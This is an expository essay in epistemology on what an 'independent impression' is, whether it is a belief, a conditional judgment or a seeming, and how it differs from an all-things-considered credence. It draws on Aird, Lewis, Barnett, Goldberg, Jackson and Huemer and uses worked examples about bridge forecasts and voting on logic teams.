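# Independent impressions: belief, seeming or evidence?

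## What is an independent impression?

An independent impression is the view a person reaches on a question while setting aside what other people believe about it. Its usual counterpart is the all-things-considered credence, which is the person's degree of confidence after taking everything into account, including other people's opinions. The two can differ widely. A radiologist may look at a scan and see a harmless shadow, then order a biopsy after learning that four colleagues see a tumour. The shadow still looks harmless to her, but she no longer thinks it is probably harmless.

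Bloggers and forum writers interested in good reasoning have used the distinction since 2008, mostly to advise people to keep the two views apart. It also bears on a debate in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, about what people should do when someone equally competent disagrees with them. The practical advice leaves open what sort of state the radiologist is in when she reports that the shadow looks harmless to her.

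Suppose Nora and Omar are engineers who have assessed many bridges, and their past forecasts have been equally accurate. A county gives them both the same file on an old bridge, with inspection reports, load tests and traffic figures, and asks how likely it is that the bridge will have to close within ten years. They work in separate rooms. Nora arrives at 0.6 and Omar at 0.1, and then they compare their estimates.

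Until the comparison, 0.6 is both Nora's independent impression and her all-things-considered credence. Afterwards the two may differ. Suppose her all-things-considered credence moves to 0.35, halfway to Omar's. (Philosophers dispute whether she should move that far, or at all.) She can still explain and argue for 0.6, and she would go back to it if Omar turned out to have read the wrong file.

### What counts towards the impression

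Many later posts link to the definition in *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021), a short post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Michael Aird describes your independent impression as essentially what you would believe if you did not adjust your beliefs in response to disagreement with your peers. It leaves out what you know about other people's views and how much you trust their judgment. Aird adds that your impression can still take into account other people's reasons, as far as you know them, but not the mere fact that they hold their views.

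Suppose Omar tells Nora that the alarming corrosion readings came from a faulty gauge, and points to a note on the last page of the file. She reads the note, sees that he is right, and lowers her probability to 0.4. On Aird's definition her independent impression is now 0.4, because she has responded to a fact about the bridge and would have done the same had she found the note herself. If Omar instead tells her only that his probability is 0.1, and she lowers hers to 0.35 because his record is as good as hers, her independent impression is still 0.6.

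The word "independent" is slightly misleading, because an impression can rest almost entirely on other people's arguments and still qualify. But an engineer who looks up a survey of her profession and shifts her view towards its average has moved away from her independent impression, even if she never speaks to a colleague.

Aird tries to keep track of both views, to say which one he is reporting, and to base his decisions on the all-things-considered one. In his example, it seems plausible to him that an unrecoverable dystopia is more likely than human extinction. Few people who have thought hard about such risks appear to agree, so his all-things-considered belief is closer to the majority's, and he uses that belief to choose what to work on.

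### Some vocabulary

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Nora's 0.6 means she finds closure somewhat more likely than not.

*Core evidence* is the data and arguments that bear on the question itself, apart from anyone's opinion of them. Here it is the contents of the file. *Testimonial evidence* is the evidence that comes from other people holding certain opinions, such as Omar saying 0.1 after reading the file. In everyday speech, "testimony" covers anything we learn from another person's word, which would include most of the file, since Nora did not measure the steel herself. The term is used more narrowly here, so an inspector's report that a girder has lost four millimetres is core evidence even though Nora learns it from the inspector, but the inspector's opinion that the bridge is doomed is testimonial evidence.

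An opinion is evidence because of the track record of the person who holds it. If Omar is a good forecaster, few of the bridges he gives a 0.1 chance of closing actually close, so his number is evidence about this bridge even for someone who has never opened the file. Nora's number is evidence in the same way, even for Nora herself.

An *epistemic peer* is someone as well informed and as reliable on a question as oneself. Nora and Omar are peers by stipulation. Real people rarely know with much confidence whether they are peers, and much practical disagreement is about who counts as one.

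*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how reliably one has judged the other evidence. If Nora learns that she had a fever when she read the file, she learns nothing about the steel, but she has a reason to doubt her reading of the reports. Omar's answer may also give her a reason to doubt it, since one explanation of the gap between 0.6 and 0.1 is that she made a mistake. However, Aird excludes from an independent impression only what one knows of other people's beliefs and trustworthiness, so Nora's includes her adjustment for the fever but not her adjustment for Omar's answer.

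A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. Some defeaters are direct evidence that the belief is false. A letter showing that the county replaced the girders last year would be this kind of defeater for Nora's forecast. Others, called undercutting defeaters, undermine the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false, such as the note about the faulty gauge. Much of the debate among epistemologists of disagreement is about whether Omar's bare "0.1" defeats Nora's justification for 0.6, and if so, in which way.

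### Where the term came from

The term grew out of an argument about conformity. In *Conformity Questions*, written for Overcoming Bias, then a group blog, the programmer Hal Finney (2008) revisited a classic experiment in which a group contradicts what a lone subject can see. A quarter of the subjects never gave way in twelve trials, only 5 per cent gave way every time, and 32 per cent of all answers were wrong. Finney was dismayed that the subjects were so independent. He argued that if eight people tell you that your perceptions are mistaken, they are usually right, and you should go along with them.

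A commenter, Rolf Nelson, then complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion each person has before factoring in everyone else's. Finney's own argument shows why one might want such a term. Eight people's opinions outweigh one person's only if all eight looked for themselves. If seven of them copied the first, the lone dissenter faces a single observation repeated eight times. In *Naming beliefs*, Finney (2008) took up the complaint and described these opinions as the ones people would hold if they did not let the majority's disagreement sway them. He thought these were arguably the more helpful beliefs to know.

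According to the short history in the EA Forum's wiki entry *Independent impression*, Finney asked readers for a name, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the blog, suggested "independent impression". Anna Salamon and others supported his suggestion, though no clear consensus emerged. Yudkowsky also offered "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression", while the economist Robin Hanson offered "independent belief" and "first impression". These names don't all refer to the same kind of thing, since a thought, an impression and a belief are different.

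In 2009 Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed on LessWrong, a related community site, that people should separate their "individual impressions" from their beliefs. The idea was little used until about 2017, when the researcher Katja Grace applied it in several posts. That year a commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* credited one of her posts with reviving the terminology.

The essay that prompted the comment had reached the same distinction by its own route. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argued for a severe form of deference, on which your own conviction should weigh no more than that of any one other peer. Gregory Lewis saw that the policy runs into a bookkeeping problem. In his example Adam and Beatrice are perfect peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Beatrice does what Lewis recommends and moves to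 the midpoint, 0.6, while Adam stays put. Now Charlie arrives, privately judges the matter at 0.4, and averages his own figure with the two he hears:

(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6

But Beatrice's 0.6 is already half Adam's. Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times and Beatrice only half a time. What he needed was the average of the three original judgments:

(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.53

The error is small with three people, but Lewis warns that in larger groups it could produce a consensus on a view that the members should find implausible on their own judgments. To prevent this, he gives each person two numbers, a "credence by my lights" and a "credence all things considered". Beatrice can then say that by her lights the figure is 0.4, although her actual credence is 0.6.

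Claire Zabel pointed out that the earlier discussion had called these "impressions" and "beliefs". Lewis had not come across that pair of terms. He liked "impression", having considered "image" himself, but doubted that outsiders would understand "belief" in the intended sense. Aird did not claim that the idea in his 2021 post was original. He wanted a short, clear statement of it that he could link to.

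### Definitions that come apart

Nora's independent impression is 0.6 under Nelson's, Aird's and the wiki's wording while she is working alone from the file. Once she has talked to Omar, the three wordings no longer all give the same answer.

The wiki defines an independent impression as "a belief formed through a process that excludes epistemic deference" to what others believe, where deference means adopting a view because someone else holds it. Whether a belief qualifies therefore depends on how it was formed. If Nora's only credence is now 0.35, she no longer has the independent impression she had an hour ago, because she formed her new credence partly by deference. Under the wiki's definition, she could still have one only if she believed two things at once, giving closure both 0.6 and 0.35.

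Aird's definition avoids this problem because it concerns what Nora *would* believe under a certain condition, and she may well meet that description whatever she believes now. But then the independent impression need not be anything in her mind, just as the weight she would be if she gave up sugar is not a second weight she has now. Yet when a reader of Aird's post proposed the names "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs", he replied that he saw independent impressions as "a subset of what forms our all-things-considered beliefs". That makes the impression an ingredient of an actual belief, which a merely hypothetical belief cannot be, though Nora's opinion about what she would believe can be. Aird's definition and his reply therefore do not quite fit together, and they suggest different answers about what the impression is.

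Nelson's wording refers to the opinion a person has *before* factoring in the others. If someone had written Nora's 0.6 on the cover of Omar's copy, and he had taken it into account from the first page, he would never have had such an opinion. On Aird's definition he might still have an independent impression, provided there is a fact about what he would have concluded without seeing the number.

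Salamon and Rayhawk defined an individual impression differently, as one that rests only on evidence one has verified oneself. Taken strictly, this leaves Nora with almost no impression, since she has never inspected the bridge. Hanson welcomed the proposal but noted that its boundary was unclear. He asked whether someone who has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia, or someone who dimly remembers looking it up long ago, has an impression or a belief. Aird's version has a similar problem in a different place, because a good encyclopedia article partly reports the facts and partly records what experts have come to think.

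It is also unclear whether an independent impression includes corrections for your own likely errors. One commenter under *In defence of epistemic modesty* wanted three categories instead of two: the model you get by reasoning about a problem from the inside; a private signal, which corrects that model for its likely errors and for how similar cases have turned out; and a final belief that takes in the views of peers. Nora might start with a figure of 0.6 for the bridge, then lower it to 0.5 before hearing from anyone because she knows she tends to overrate the danger with steel bridges. Either figure could count as her view "by her lights", but by Aird's test her impression is 0.5.

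### Three candidate answers

One answer is that an independent impression is a belief that Nora holds on the core evidence and keeps even while she gives weight to Omar's view. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who has dissenting opinions in macroeconomics but also respects the profession's consensus, and who accepts that this involves "two levels of belief about what is true". The philosopher Zach Barnett has a closely related notion of an inclination, which is a judgment based on one's own assessment of the core evidence alone.

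Another answer is that the impression is a seeming, a state in which something appears true to a person whether or not they believe it. A commenter on Lewis's essay suggested "seemings" as a name for credences by one's own lights, and compared them with optical illusions, in which things look one way even to people who know they are another. Some epistemologists hold that a seeming gives a person some justification for believing what seems true, even without further argument.

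The remaining answer is that the impression is a piece of evidence, like a reading from an instrument. Nora then has to decide how much weight to give her own 0.6 and Omar's 0.1. Lewis treats impressions this way, holding that the fact that something appears true to you should count, other things being equal, for no more than the knowledge that it appears true to someone else. But Nora's 0.6, unlike an instrument reading, came from her own thinking about corrosion and traffic. If she now adds it to them as another fact in favour of closure, she counts the same evidence twice.

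## Is an independent impression a belief?

People's beliefs guide their bets, their actions and what they assert without qualification. So one way to find out whether Nora still believes her 0.6, after Omar's 0.1 has moved her to 0.35, is to ask whether the 0.6 still guides any of these. Suppose someone offers her a ticket that pays £100 if the bridge closes within ten years. Before she spoke to Omar, she would have paid up to £60 for it. Now she will pay at most £35.

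The same goes for her advice. If the county should book a contractor only when closure is more likely than not, Nora now advises against booking one. She can't say without qualification that the bridge will probably close, because she thinks it probably won't. She can say that it probably will on her own reading of the file, but a listener who missed that qualification would get her opinion wrong.

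A probability of 0.6 is too low for what philosophers call outright belief, which is taking something to be so. Nora never believed outright that the bridge would close, so the question in her case is whether 0.6 is still one of her credences. The radiologist's impression is firmer, because the shadow on the scan looks harmless to her. The question in her case is whether she believes it is harmless, and the biopsy she has ordered suggests that she doesn't.

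Impressions still affect what people do. Barnett (2019), in *Philosophy Without Belief*, describes a doctor, Holly, who is one of fifty working on the same illness. Forty-five think drug X works better, while Holly and four others think drug Y does. In their past disagreements, the majority has been right nine times out of ten. Barnett thinks it would be irresponsible for Holly to prescribe anything but X. But she may have good reason to spend her research time on Y, because the group will probably find the best drug sooner if a few people study the less popular one, and because doctors tend to do their best research on the drug that seems best to them.

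Holly's impression does not guide her research in the way that her beliefs guide her prescriptions, though this might suggest that it does. Both reasons for studying Y are things she believes all things considered, one about how research groups succeed and one about how doctors work. Her impression comes into the second only as a fact about herself. She is not relying on Y working better, as she would be if she gave Y to a patient.

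### What Ash's answer is not

In *Six Roles for Inclination* (*Mind*, 2024), Barnett went on to ask what sort of state an impression is. His main example is a logic team of five players who all get the same problem, with two possible answers, p and not-p. Each player works through it alone and votes, and the team scores a point if at least three votes are right. One player, Ash, gets p. Before voting, she glimpses the answer sheet of Violet, the team's best logician, and sees not-p. Ash now thinks not-p is more likely, though she still gets p when she does the problem. Her inclination, in Barnett's sense, is toward p.

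Ash's inclination can differ from what she believed first. The two match in the original story only because she worked on the problem before Violet's answer reached her. Suppose she had looked at Violet's sheet before starting. She would have begun confident of not-p, then worked out p to her surprise, and ended up still favouring not-p. She would never have believed p, yet p would be her own answer just as much as in the original story. Omar would be in the same position if Nora's number were on the cover of his file.

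Barnett rejects the view that the inclination is an ordinary belief about what the core evidence supports. When Ash works on a logic problem, the core evidence is the problem itself, which certainly supports the correct answer. Violet is probably right, so the correct answer is probably not-p. Ash should therefore believe that the core evidence probably supports not-p, even though she gets p when she assesses it herself. Much the same applies to Nora, though her case isn't deductive. Omar read the same file, and his answer gives her a reason to think that it supports a lower number than the one she took from it.

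Barnett gives a counterexample to a more tempting analysis, on which an inclination is what Ash *would* believe if the core evidence were all she had. In his example, Ash always looks at her teammates' answers unless none of them is there, and when she is alone she gets so anxious that she comes up with nothing. If the core evidence were all she had, she would be alone, and so she would have no answer. The analysis therefore implies that she has no inclination on the problem in front of her, even though she has just worked out p.

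Aird's definition of an independent impression is also counterfactual. The case of anxious Ash doesn't refute it directly, because Ash could look at the other sheets and fail to adjust to them, but a similar case is a problem for it. Suppose Nora is so fair-minded that she would fail to adjust to Omar only if she were furious with him, and that she misreads tables when she is furious. If she did not adjust to Omar, her credence might then be 0.9, but nobody would call that her impression of the bridge.

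A natural repair is to add that the person reasons perfectly in the imagined situation, which rules out both the anxiety and the fury. Barnett replies that this returns to an analysis he has already rejected. Someone who reasons perfectly from the core evidence concludes whatever that evidence supports. To learn what she would conclude, Ash therefore has to ask what the evidence supports, and her best guide to that is Violet. The repair would also give Ash and Violet the same inclination, since perfect reasoners would agree about a logic problem, leaving no way to describe the difference between them.

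### A judgment with some evidence removed

Barnett concludes that an inclination is a conditional judgment, one based on different evidence from what the person actually has. Most conditional judgments add a supposition to the person's evidence, as when someone judges that a candidate will win the presidency, supposing she wins Ohio. An inclination instead leaves some of the evidence out. Barnett compares it to the judgment of jurors who have seen a video of the crime, and whom the judge then tells to disregard it because the police had no search warrant. A juror may have no doubt about what the defendant did and still judge that the rest of the evidence leaves the case unproven. Similarly, Ash's inclination is her judgment about the problem when she sets aside Violet's answer.

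Barnett admits that it is hard to say precisely what such a judgment is, and that the answer may depend on what beliefs are. He illustrates this with a crude theory on which believing something is just being disposed to bet on it. Believing something conditionally would then be a disposition to take a bet that is off unless the condition holds. An inclination would be a disposition to take a bet that comes into force only if the person loses her testimonial evidence. Nora, for example, might be offered two tickets that each pay £100 if the bridge closes. The first is an ordinary bet, and it is worth £35 to her. The second is refunded unless Omar's forecast drops out of her evidence, and she will pay up to £60 for it.

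This resembles the counterfactual analysis, but that analysis is about bets Nora would accept in some other situation, where she might be anxious or angry, while the conditional one is about a bet she would accept now. Barnett illustrates the difference in his earlier paper with Sophie Horowitz's example of Ivan, who becomes severely irrational whenever he believes that there are spiders nearby. Ivan can easily suppose that there are spiders nearby and work out what would follow, but his conclusions may be quite different from what he would think if he found one.

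It is odd to make a bet depend on losing evidence. People usually lose evidence by forgetting it, and if Nora forgot Omar's forecast, she could hardly check whether her bet was on. It is easier to imagine the forecast turning out to be worthless, say because the county gave Omar the wrong file. But learning of the mistake would also give Nora new evidence. A county that mixes up its files may also mix up its inspection reports, so she might not go back to exactly 0.6. For the same reason, asking what you would think if everyone who disagrees with you were incompetent is only a rough way to find your impression. Probability theory has a standard rule for adding evidence, and Barnett concedes that removing it is formally more problematic. Some philosophers need to remove evidence anyway, because they measure how strongly a known fact supports a theory by asking how probable the theory would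 be without that fact.

On Barnett's account, Nora does not believe that the bridge will probably close, because being confident of something on a supposition is different from being confident of it outright. Someone can be 95 per cent sure that a match will be off if it snows, but buy a ticket because they think snow is very unlikely. The account also lets Nora keep her impression without holding two conflicting beliefs, because her 0.6 and her 0.35 are relative to different bodies of evidence.

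But Nora's impression is closely related to belief. It is an opinion about the bridge that she holds now, and Barnett says he isn't proposing a fundamentally new kind of attitude. Her impression can't be worked out from her all-things-considered credence alone, since she could have reached 0.35 from 0.6 after hearing from an equal, or from 0.9 after hearing from a much better forecaster. Nora also believes outright that *if* Omar's number counts for nothing, the bridge is more likely than not to close, and she would bet on that and assert it to anyone. If something here has to be called a belief, it is this conditional one.

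### Other names, and how much to remove

Barnett lists several other philosophers who have a term for roughly this state. Miriam Schoenfield calls it a person's "judgment", Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz call it a "first-order attitude", and Alex Worsnip calls it a "personal take". Their definitions are not all the same. Schoenfield's covers what you regard, *or would regard*, as most likely to be correct on the first-order evidence alone. The words "or would regard" reintroduce the counterfactual that fails for the anxious Ash.

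The restriction to first-order evidence is also stricter than Barnett's. It excludes everything that bears on how well a person judges evidence, while Barnett mainly excludes what comes from other people's opinions. A well-known example of the stricter version is "insulated cognition", which the philosopher David Chalmers describes in *Constructing the World* (2012). Chalmers imagines a reasoner, Achilles, who comes to believe, on the evidence, that he is unreliable about arithmetic. In his insulated mode, Achilles reasons about arithmetic exactly as before, because his opinion of his own abilities has no effect on his conclusions.

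Barnett uses the idea of insulation but thinks Achilles takes it too far. Suppose a member of an admissions committee learns that she tends to rate men above equally good women. This is evidence about her judgment, but she should still use it when she forms an independent view of an applicant. The same goes for a philosopher who learns that she overvalues elegance in a theory. The view she reaches after correcting for this is still her own. This agrees with Aird's definition, under which Nora's impression already includes her adjustment for a fever.

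Disagreement that hasn't happened yet is harder to classify. Erika, another of Barnett's examples, thinks of a philosophical question that nobody has discussed. The answer p seems right to her, but she knows that philosophers she respects will split over the question as soon as they hear it, so she divides her confidence among the likely answers in advance. Since nobody has disagreed with her yet, if her impression leaves out only the opinions people actually hold, it will be as noncommittal as her all-things-considered view.

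Barnett thinks that Erika should set aside the expected disagreement too, because of what inclinations are for. If every philosopher allowed for disagreement, actual or expected, they would all end up undecided about the same questions, and nobody would pursue the less popular answers. They would still disagree, though, if they all corrected for a taste for elegance. He weighs variety and the sincerity with which people can hold their views against the accuracy that each person gives up by ignoring relevant evidence. He doesn't think this yields a clean rule, and he allows that in some cases a philosopher may either use the evidence or set it aside. So an inclination has no natural boundary between the evidence to count and the evidence to leave out. Someone who wants independent forecasts for a committee and someone who wants a variety of research projects could reasonably draw the line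 in different places.

### Impressions can be irrational

We criticise beliefs for being irrational, and we can criticise impressions in the same way. In Barnett's example, two logicians, Basil and Sage, are about to attempt a hard problem when they learn that they have taken a drug. They know from past experience that they get such problems right only about half the time after taking it. Basil correctly deduces p, while Sage loses track of a negation sign and gets not-p. Both then allow for the drug and end up with a credence of 0.5 in p.

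Basil and Sage have the same credence in p, so they would accept the same bets on p and give the same answer if asked how likely it is. But Basil might say that p is definitely true if the drug is a dud, while Sage might say that p is definitely false in that case. Only Basil is right about what the problem supports with the drug set aside, so only Basil's inclination is fully rational.

One could object that Sage's reasoning an hour ago was irrational, but that nothing is wrong with her now. Barnett replies in the later paper with a similar pair of friends, Ash and Jet. Ash correctly concludes q, Jet wrongly concludes not-q, and after comparing answers both give q a credence of one half. If Jet became convinced that Ash had merely guessed, he would go back to believing not-q because of a bad argument. He is disposed to do that now, even while his credence in q is reasonable, and Ash has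 no such disposition.

These examples are easy to judge because a logic problem has one right answer, whereas 0.6 and 0.5 could both be reasonable readings of a file on an old bridge. But if Nora got to 0.6 by misreading the units in a column of figures, her impression is faulty in the same way as Sage's, and it remains faulty after she has sensibly moved to 0.35.

Impressions are also connected to understanding in a way that beliefs are not. Barnett believes economists who tell him that running a large trade deficit can be good for a country. When he thinks it through himself, it still seems to him that a country should avoid debt just as a household should. His belief may be true and well justified, and he thinks it may even be knowledge. But he doesn't understand why trade deficits can be beneficial, and if an economist explained it step by step, his inclination would probably change along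 with his understanding.

He also suggests that a perfect inclination might be enough for a kind of understanding, even without belief. In one example, Ash correctly proposes that certain cicadas emerge every thirteen years because a prime number keeps them from coinciding with predators that appear every two, three or four years. Violet, a colleague she respects, then claims to have a better explanation but doesn't say what it is, and Ash suspends belief in her own. She can presumably still explain her proposal and answer objections to it as well as before. Barnett is tentative because it is disputed whether understanding consists in such abilities or only tends to come with them.

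### Voting for an answer you think is wrong

Logic teams seem to provide a case in which people should act on their impressions and not their beliefs. Barnett supposes that Violet is right on 90 per cent of problems, that each of the other four players is right on 75 per cent, and that their answers are statistically independent, so that whether one player is right makes no difference to the chance that another is. If each player votes for her own answer, the team is right when Violet and at least two of the others are right, or when Violet is wrong and at least three of the others are right:

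0.90 × 0.949 + 0.10 × 0.738 ≈ 0.928

Barnett rounds this to 93 per cent. If everyone copies Violet, the team does only as well as she does, at 90 per cent. The underlying result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that under certain assumptions a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. A group of independent voters can also be more reliable than its best member, but it loses this advantage if everyone copies her.

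Barnett takes these assumptions to show that Ash should vote for p. But the two figures compare a team in which everyone votes her own answer with a team in which everyone copies, and Ash controls only one vote. Suppose that she copies Violet and the other three vote for their own answers. Violet's answer now has two votes, so when she is right the team needs only one of the three to be right as well, and when she is wrong it needs all three:

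0.90 × 0.984 + 0.10 × 0.422 ≈ 0.928

The team's score is exactly the same as before. Ash's vote matters only if the other four have split two against two. If she and Violet disagree in that case, Ash and two others got p, while Violet and one other got not-p. One of the others on each side cancels out, which leaves two 75 per cent players against Violet. A 75 per cent player's answer has odds of 3 to 1 in its favour, so two of them agreeing independently have odds of 9 to 1, the same as Violet's. p and not-p are therefore equally likely, and it makes no difference how Ash votes. The team begins to lose points only when a second player copies Violet, because then her answer has three votes and always wins.

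So Barnett's numbers support a policy for the team, but they give Ash no reason to vote for p if she can assume the others will follow the policy. If Violet is slightly less reliable, Ash does have a reason. This table shows how often the team is right when Violet is right 90 or 85 per cent of the time.

| | Violet at 90% | Violet at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Each player votes for her own answer | 92.8% | 91.8% |
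| Ash alone copies Violet | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Everyone copies Violet | 90.0% | 85.0% |

In the right-hand column, Ash's copying lowers the team's accuracy by 1.8 points. On about 77 of every thousand problems, she disagrees with Violet and her vote decides the result. Ash is right on about 47 of them and Violet on about 30.

Ash's own answer has odds of 3 to 1 in its favour, and Violet's has odds of 17 to 3. Once Ash has seen both, the odds on p are 9 to 17, so her credence in p should be about 0.35. If she supposes that her vote will decide the result, she is supposing that two of the other players agree with her and one agrees with Violet. The odds on p then rise to 27 to 17, and her credence on that supposition should be about 0.61. She should therefore vote for p but decline an even bet on p as she votes, because her actual credence in p is still about 0.35.

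Barnett notes that Allan Hazlett draws a different conclusion from a closely related case, suggesting that someone in Ash's position might have reason to *believe* her original answer. On these figures Barnett is right and Hazlett is wrong, because the usefulness of a vote for p does not raise the 0.35.

It is less clear that the vote expresses Ash's inclination. The 0.61 is an ordinary conditional credence in p, based on everything she knows, including Violet's answer, plus the supposition that her vote decides. Her own working matters because it is one of the things she knows. If Violet were right 95 per cent of the time, Ash's inclination would still be p, but her credence in p on the supposition that her vote decides would be only about 0.32, and she should copy Violet's answer. Barnett agrees that Ash should defer if Violet is far more reliable. He adds that she should also copy if their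 errors tend to coincide, for instance if Violet goes wrong only on advanced problems that Ash can't do either. So "vote for your inclination" is a good rule of thumb for many groups, but where it holds, it does so because of what the voters believe about their own and each other's reliability.

### Holding a view you think is probably false

People usually describe an impression as "my view", not as a bet or a vote, and they mean it. If they think the view is probably false, they can seem insincere or confused. Barnett's 2019 paper discusses this problem for philosophers. He assumes that conciliationism is true, so people often shouldn't believe things that equally trustworthy people dispute. He also assumes that many philosophical disputes are of this kind. To support the second assumption, he quotes the epistemologist David Christensen, who points out that the people who disagree with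 him on one philosophical question often agree with him on the next, so he can't reasonably think that he belongs to an especially intelligent or careful subgroup.

Given these assumptions, philosophers are irrational if they believe their controversial views, and seem insincere in holding them if they don't. Barnett calls this the sincere philosopher's dilemma. Competitive debaters don't need to believe what they defend, but he thinks philosophy would lose something if philosophers were like debaters, because many philosophers defend positions their own thinking has led them to.

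He first considers whether sincerity requires belief. Suppose outright belief is confidence of at least 0.75, and you solve a certain type of difficult maths problem correctly 74 per cent of the time. You never quite believe your answers, but you still give them sincerely. This doesn't help philosophers much, though, since the considerations that rule out believing a disputed view also tend to rule out being 74 per cent sure of it.

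Sanford Goldberg argues in *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement* (2013) that it is inappropriate to believe something if you think the evidence doesn't strongly support it over its denial, and that long-running disagreement among capable philosophers should make each of them doubt that the evidence is that strong. But they can still hold a weaker attitude, which he calls attitudinal speculation. Someone who speculates that p regards p as more likely than not-p, while accepting that the total evidence doesn't warrant belief. This corresponds roughly to a credence above 0.5 and below the threshold for belief.

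Goldberg thinks that having a philosophical view also involves being ready to defend it, so he describes the whole attitude as regarding the view as defensible. This gives him an account of sincerity. When philosophers argue about a question on which they all know there is entrenched disagreement, they expect a speaker to regard what she asserts as defensible and to be ready to defend it, but not to believe it. She is sincere if she meets that expectation.

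Barnett objects that speculation requires too much confidence. If three theories of ethics were about equally popular, a conciliationist should give her favourite a credence of about one third, so she could not speculate that it is true. He considers relaxing the definition so that she need only regard her theory as the most likely option. But then whether she speculates depends on how we list the options. If her credences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, her theory is the most likely of the three but less likely than its own denial.

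Barnett's main counterexample is Turning Tide. Pat is a physicalist about the mind: she thinks that everything, including the mind, is physical. Most philosophers in the field agree with her. Later the majority switches to dualism, which holds that the mind is something beyond the physical. Pat studies the new arguments and finds them weak, and the old objections to physicalism seem as defective to her as ever. Because she respects her colleagues, her all-things-considered credence in physicalism drops below one half. On Goldberg's proposal, physicalism can no longer be her view, and she might even have to become a dualist, although the arguments strike her just as they did before. Barnett thinks it more sensible to say that she is still a physicalist. On his account, her view is what she is inclined to think when she sets aside other philosophers' opinions, and only how she would bet has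 changed.

Goldberg partly anticipated this. In a footnote he says that defending a long shot would not by itself make someone unreasonable, because defending a view partly means taking on the job of giving reasons for it and answering objections. But he finds it slightly perverse to do this without expecting the evidence to favour the view in the end, and Pat needn't expect that. Speculation is also a poor account of an impression, whatever its merits as an account of having a view, because it depends on the total evidence and so changes when other people's opinions change. Nora, at 0.35, doesn't speculate that the bridge will close, though her impression is still that it probably will.

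Barnett says he is in Pat's position himself on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. You may take a closed box, or both the closed box and a thousand dollars in plain sight. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted you would leave the thousand, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. When Barnett thinks about it, the case for taking only the closed box seems stronger to him. But many of the decision theorists he respects most would take both, and if he had to bet on who is right, he would probably bet on them. He still calls himself a one-boxer, because that is the position he finds convincing and the one he can best defend.

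He finds some support for this in how philosophers argue. A survey found that most philosophers think free will is compatible with determinism, but nobody would publish a paper that defended this claim by citing the survey. If philosophical arguments were meant to get readers to *believe* their conclusions, the survey would be relevant evidence, and it would be strange to ban it. The ban makes sense if the arguments are meant to affect readers' inclinations, which the survey can't do.

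Elizabeth Jackson defends a more direct solution, on which the philosopher simply believes her view. *How Low Can You Go?* argues that disagreement should lower a person's credence in a philosophical theory, perhaps to below one half, but that she need not stop believing it. On Jackson's account, credences closely follow the strength of the evidence, while believing something means taking a stand and representing the world as being a certain way. Similarly, if one horse has a 48 per cent chance of winning and two rivals have about a quarter each, she thinks it may be rational to believe that the favourite will win. She also complains that the alternatives to belief are spineless. She doubts that someone convinced that factory farming is wrong would find much comfort in being told by other philosophers that she may act as if it is wrong but may not believe it.

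If Jackson is right, Pat's physicalism can be a real belief. But Jackson restricts her thesis to philosophical views. She allows that two friends who calculate different shares of a restaurant bill may have to give up their beliefs, and a forecast about a bridge seems more like the bill than like physicalism. She is unsure whether belief or credence should guide action when the two diverge, though she leans towards belief, with exceptions for serious risks. If you believe that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible but have a low credence that it is, she suspects that you should err on the side of caution at the supermarket. In that case your credence guides your action, and your belief has lost much of the role that beliefs normally play.

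More importantly, beliefs in Jackson's sense can conflict with impressions. Barnett firmly believes that trade deficits are not always bad, and would assert this if asked, but his own assessment is that they are. It would be strange to say that he also believes they are always bad. So even if some people believe what their impressions favour, the impression must be distinct from the belief. It is also distinct from endorsement, the attitude Fleisher discusses in *A Defense of Endorsement*, because endorsement, like other forms of acceptance, is typically a commitment that people choose to make, and Ash can't choose which answer she gets.

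Barnett points out a gap in his own account. On his account, an inclination is the same kind of judgment that jurors make when they set a video aside. But a juror who has watched the defendant commit the crime, and who judges him innocent on the admissible evidence, doesn't sincerely think he is innocent in any sense. If Pat's physicalism and the juror's verdict are both conditional judgments, we need to know why Pat can be sincere when the juror can't.

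Barnett answers that it matters what they have set aside. The video is direct evidence about what the defendant did, and it shows the juror that the other evidence is misleading. Disagreement gives Pat a reason to think that she has made a mistake somewhere, without showing her where, and the drug gives Basil the same kind of reason. Basil thinks p and not-p equally likely, but she can defend p by going through her proof, in which every step looks correct to her. She would have little to say in defense of not-p, and she might feel that she was trying to trick you. So the view is Basil's own because her reasoning still seems right to her, as it does to someone who keeps getting 3 for a sum when the answer key says 4. Someone can make a conditional judgment without this, as the juror does.

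## Is an independent impression an intellectual seeming?

Barnett's *Six Roles for Inclination* includes a case, Answer Key, about how persistent an impression can be. You do a maths problem and get 3, but the back of the book says 4. You check your work twice more and still get 3. You can't see why the answer should be 4, but you conclude that you have probably made a mistake and that the book is right. Barnett says that 3 still seems correct to you "in a psychologically gripping sense".

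Optical illusions persist in the same way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and know they are equal. Philosophers call this unequal look a seeming, or appearance. If an independent impression is a seeming, that would explain how Nora can keep hers without believing it. It might also give her impression some authority, because an influential theory holds that seemings are what justify our beliefs.

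### Phenomenal conservatism

The philosopher Michael Huemer calls this theory phenomenal conservatism. In his book *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001), he held that when something seems to a person to be so, she "thereby has at least prima facie justification" for believing it, meaning justification that stands unless something defeats it. He revised the wording in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007) to say that when a claim seems true to someone who has no defeater for it, that person "thereby has at least some degree of justification" for believing it.

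Huemer added "at least some degree of" because a weak and wavering appearance need not fully justify a belief. He also extended the principle from beliefs that don't rest on other beliefs (2001) to justification in general (2007). His later Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Phenomenal Conservatism*, keeps the 2007 version almost word for word.

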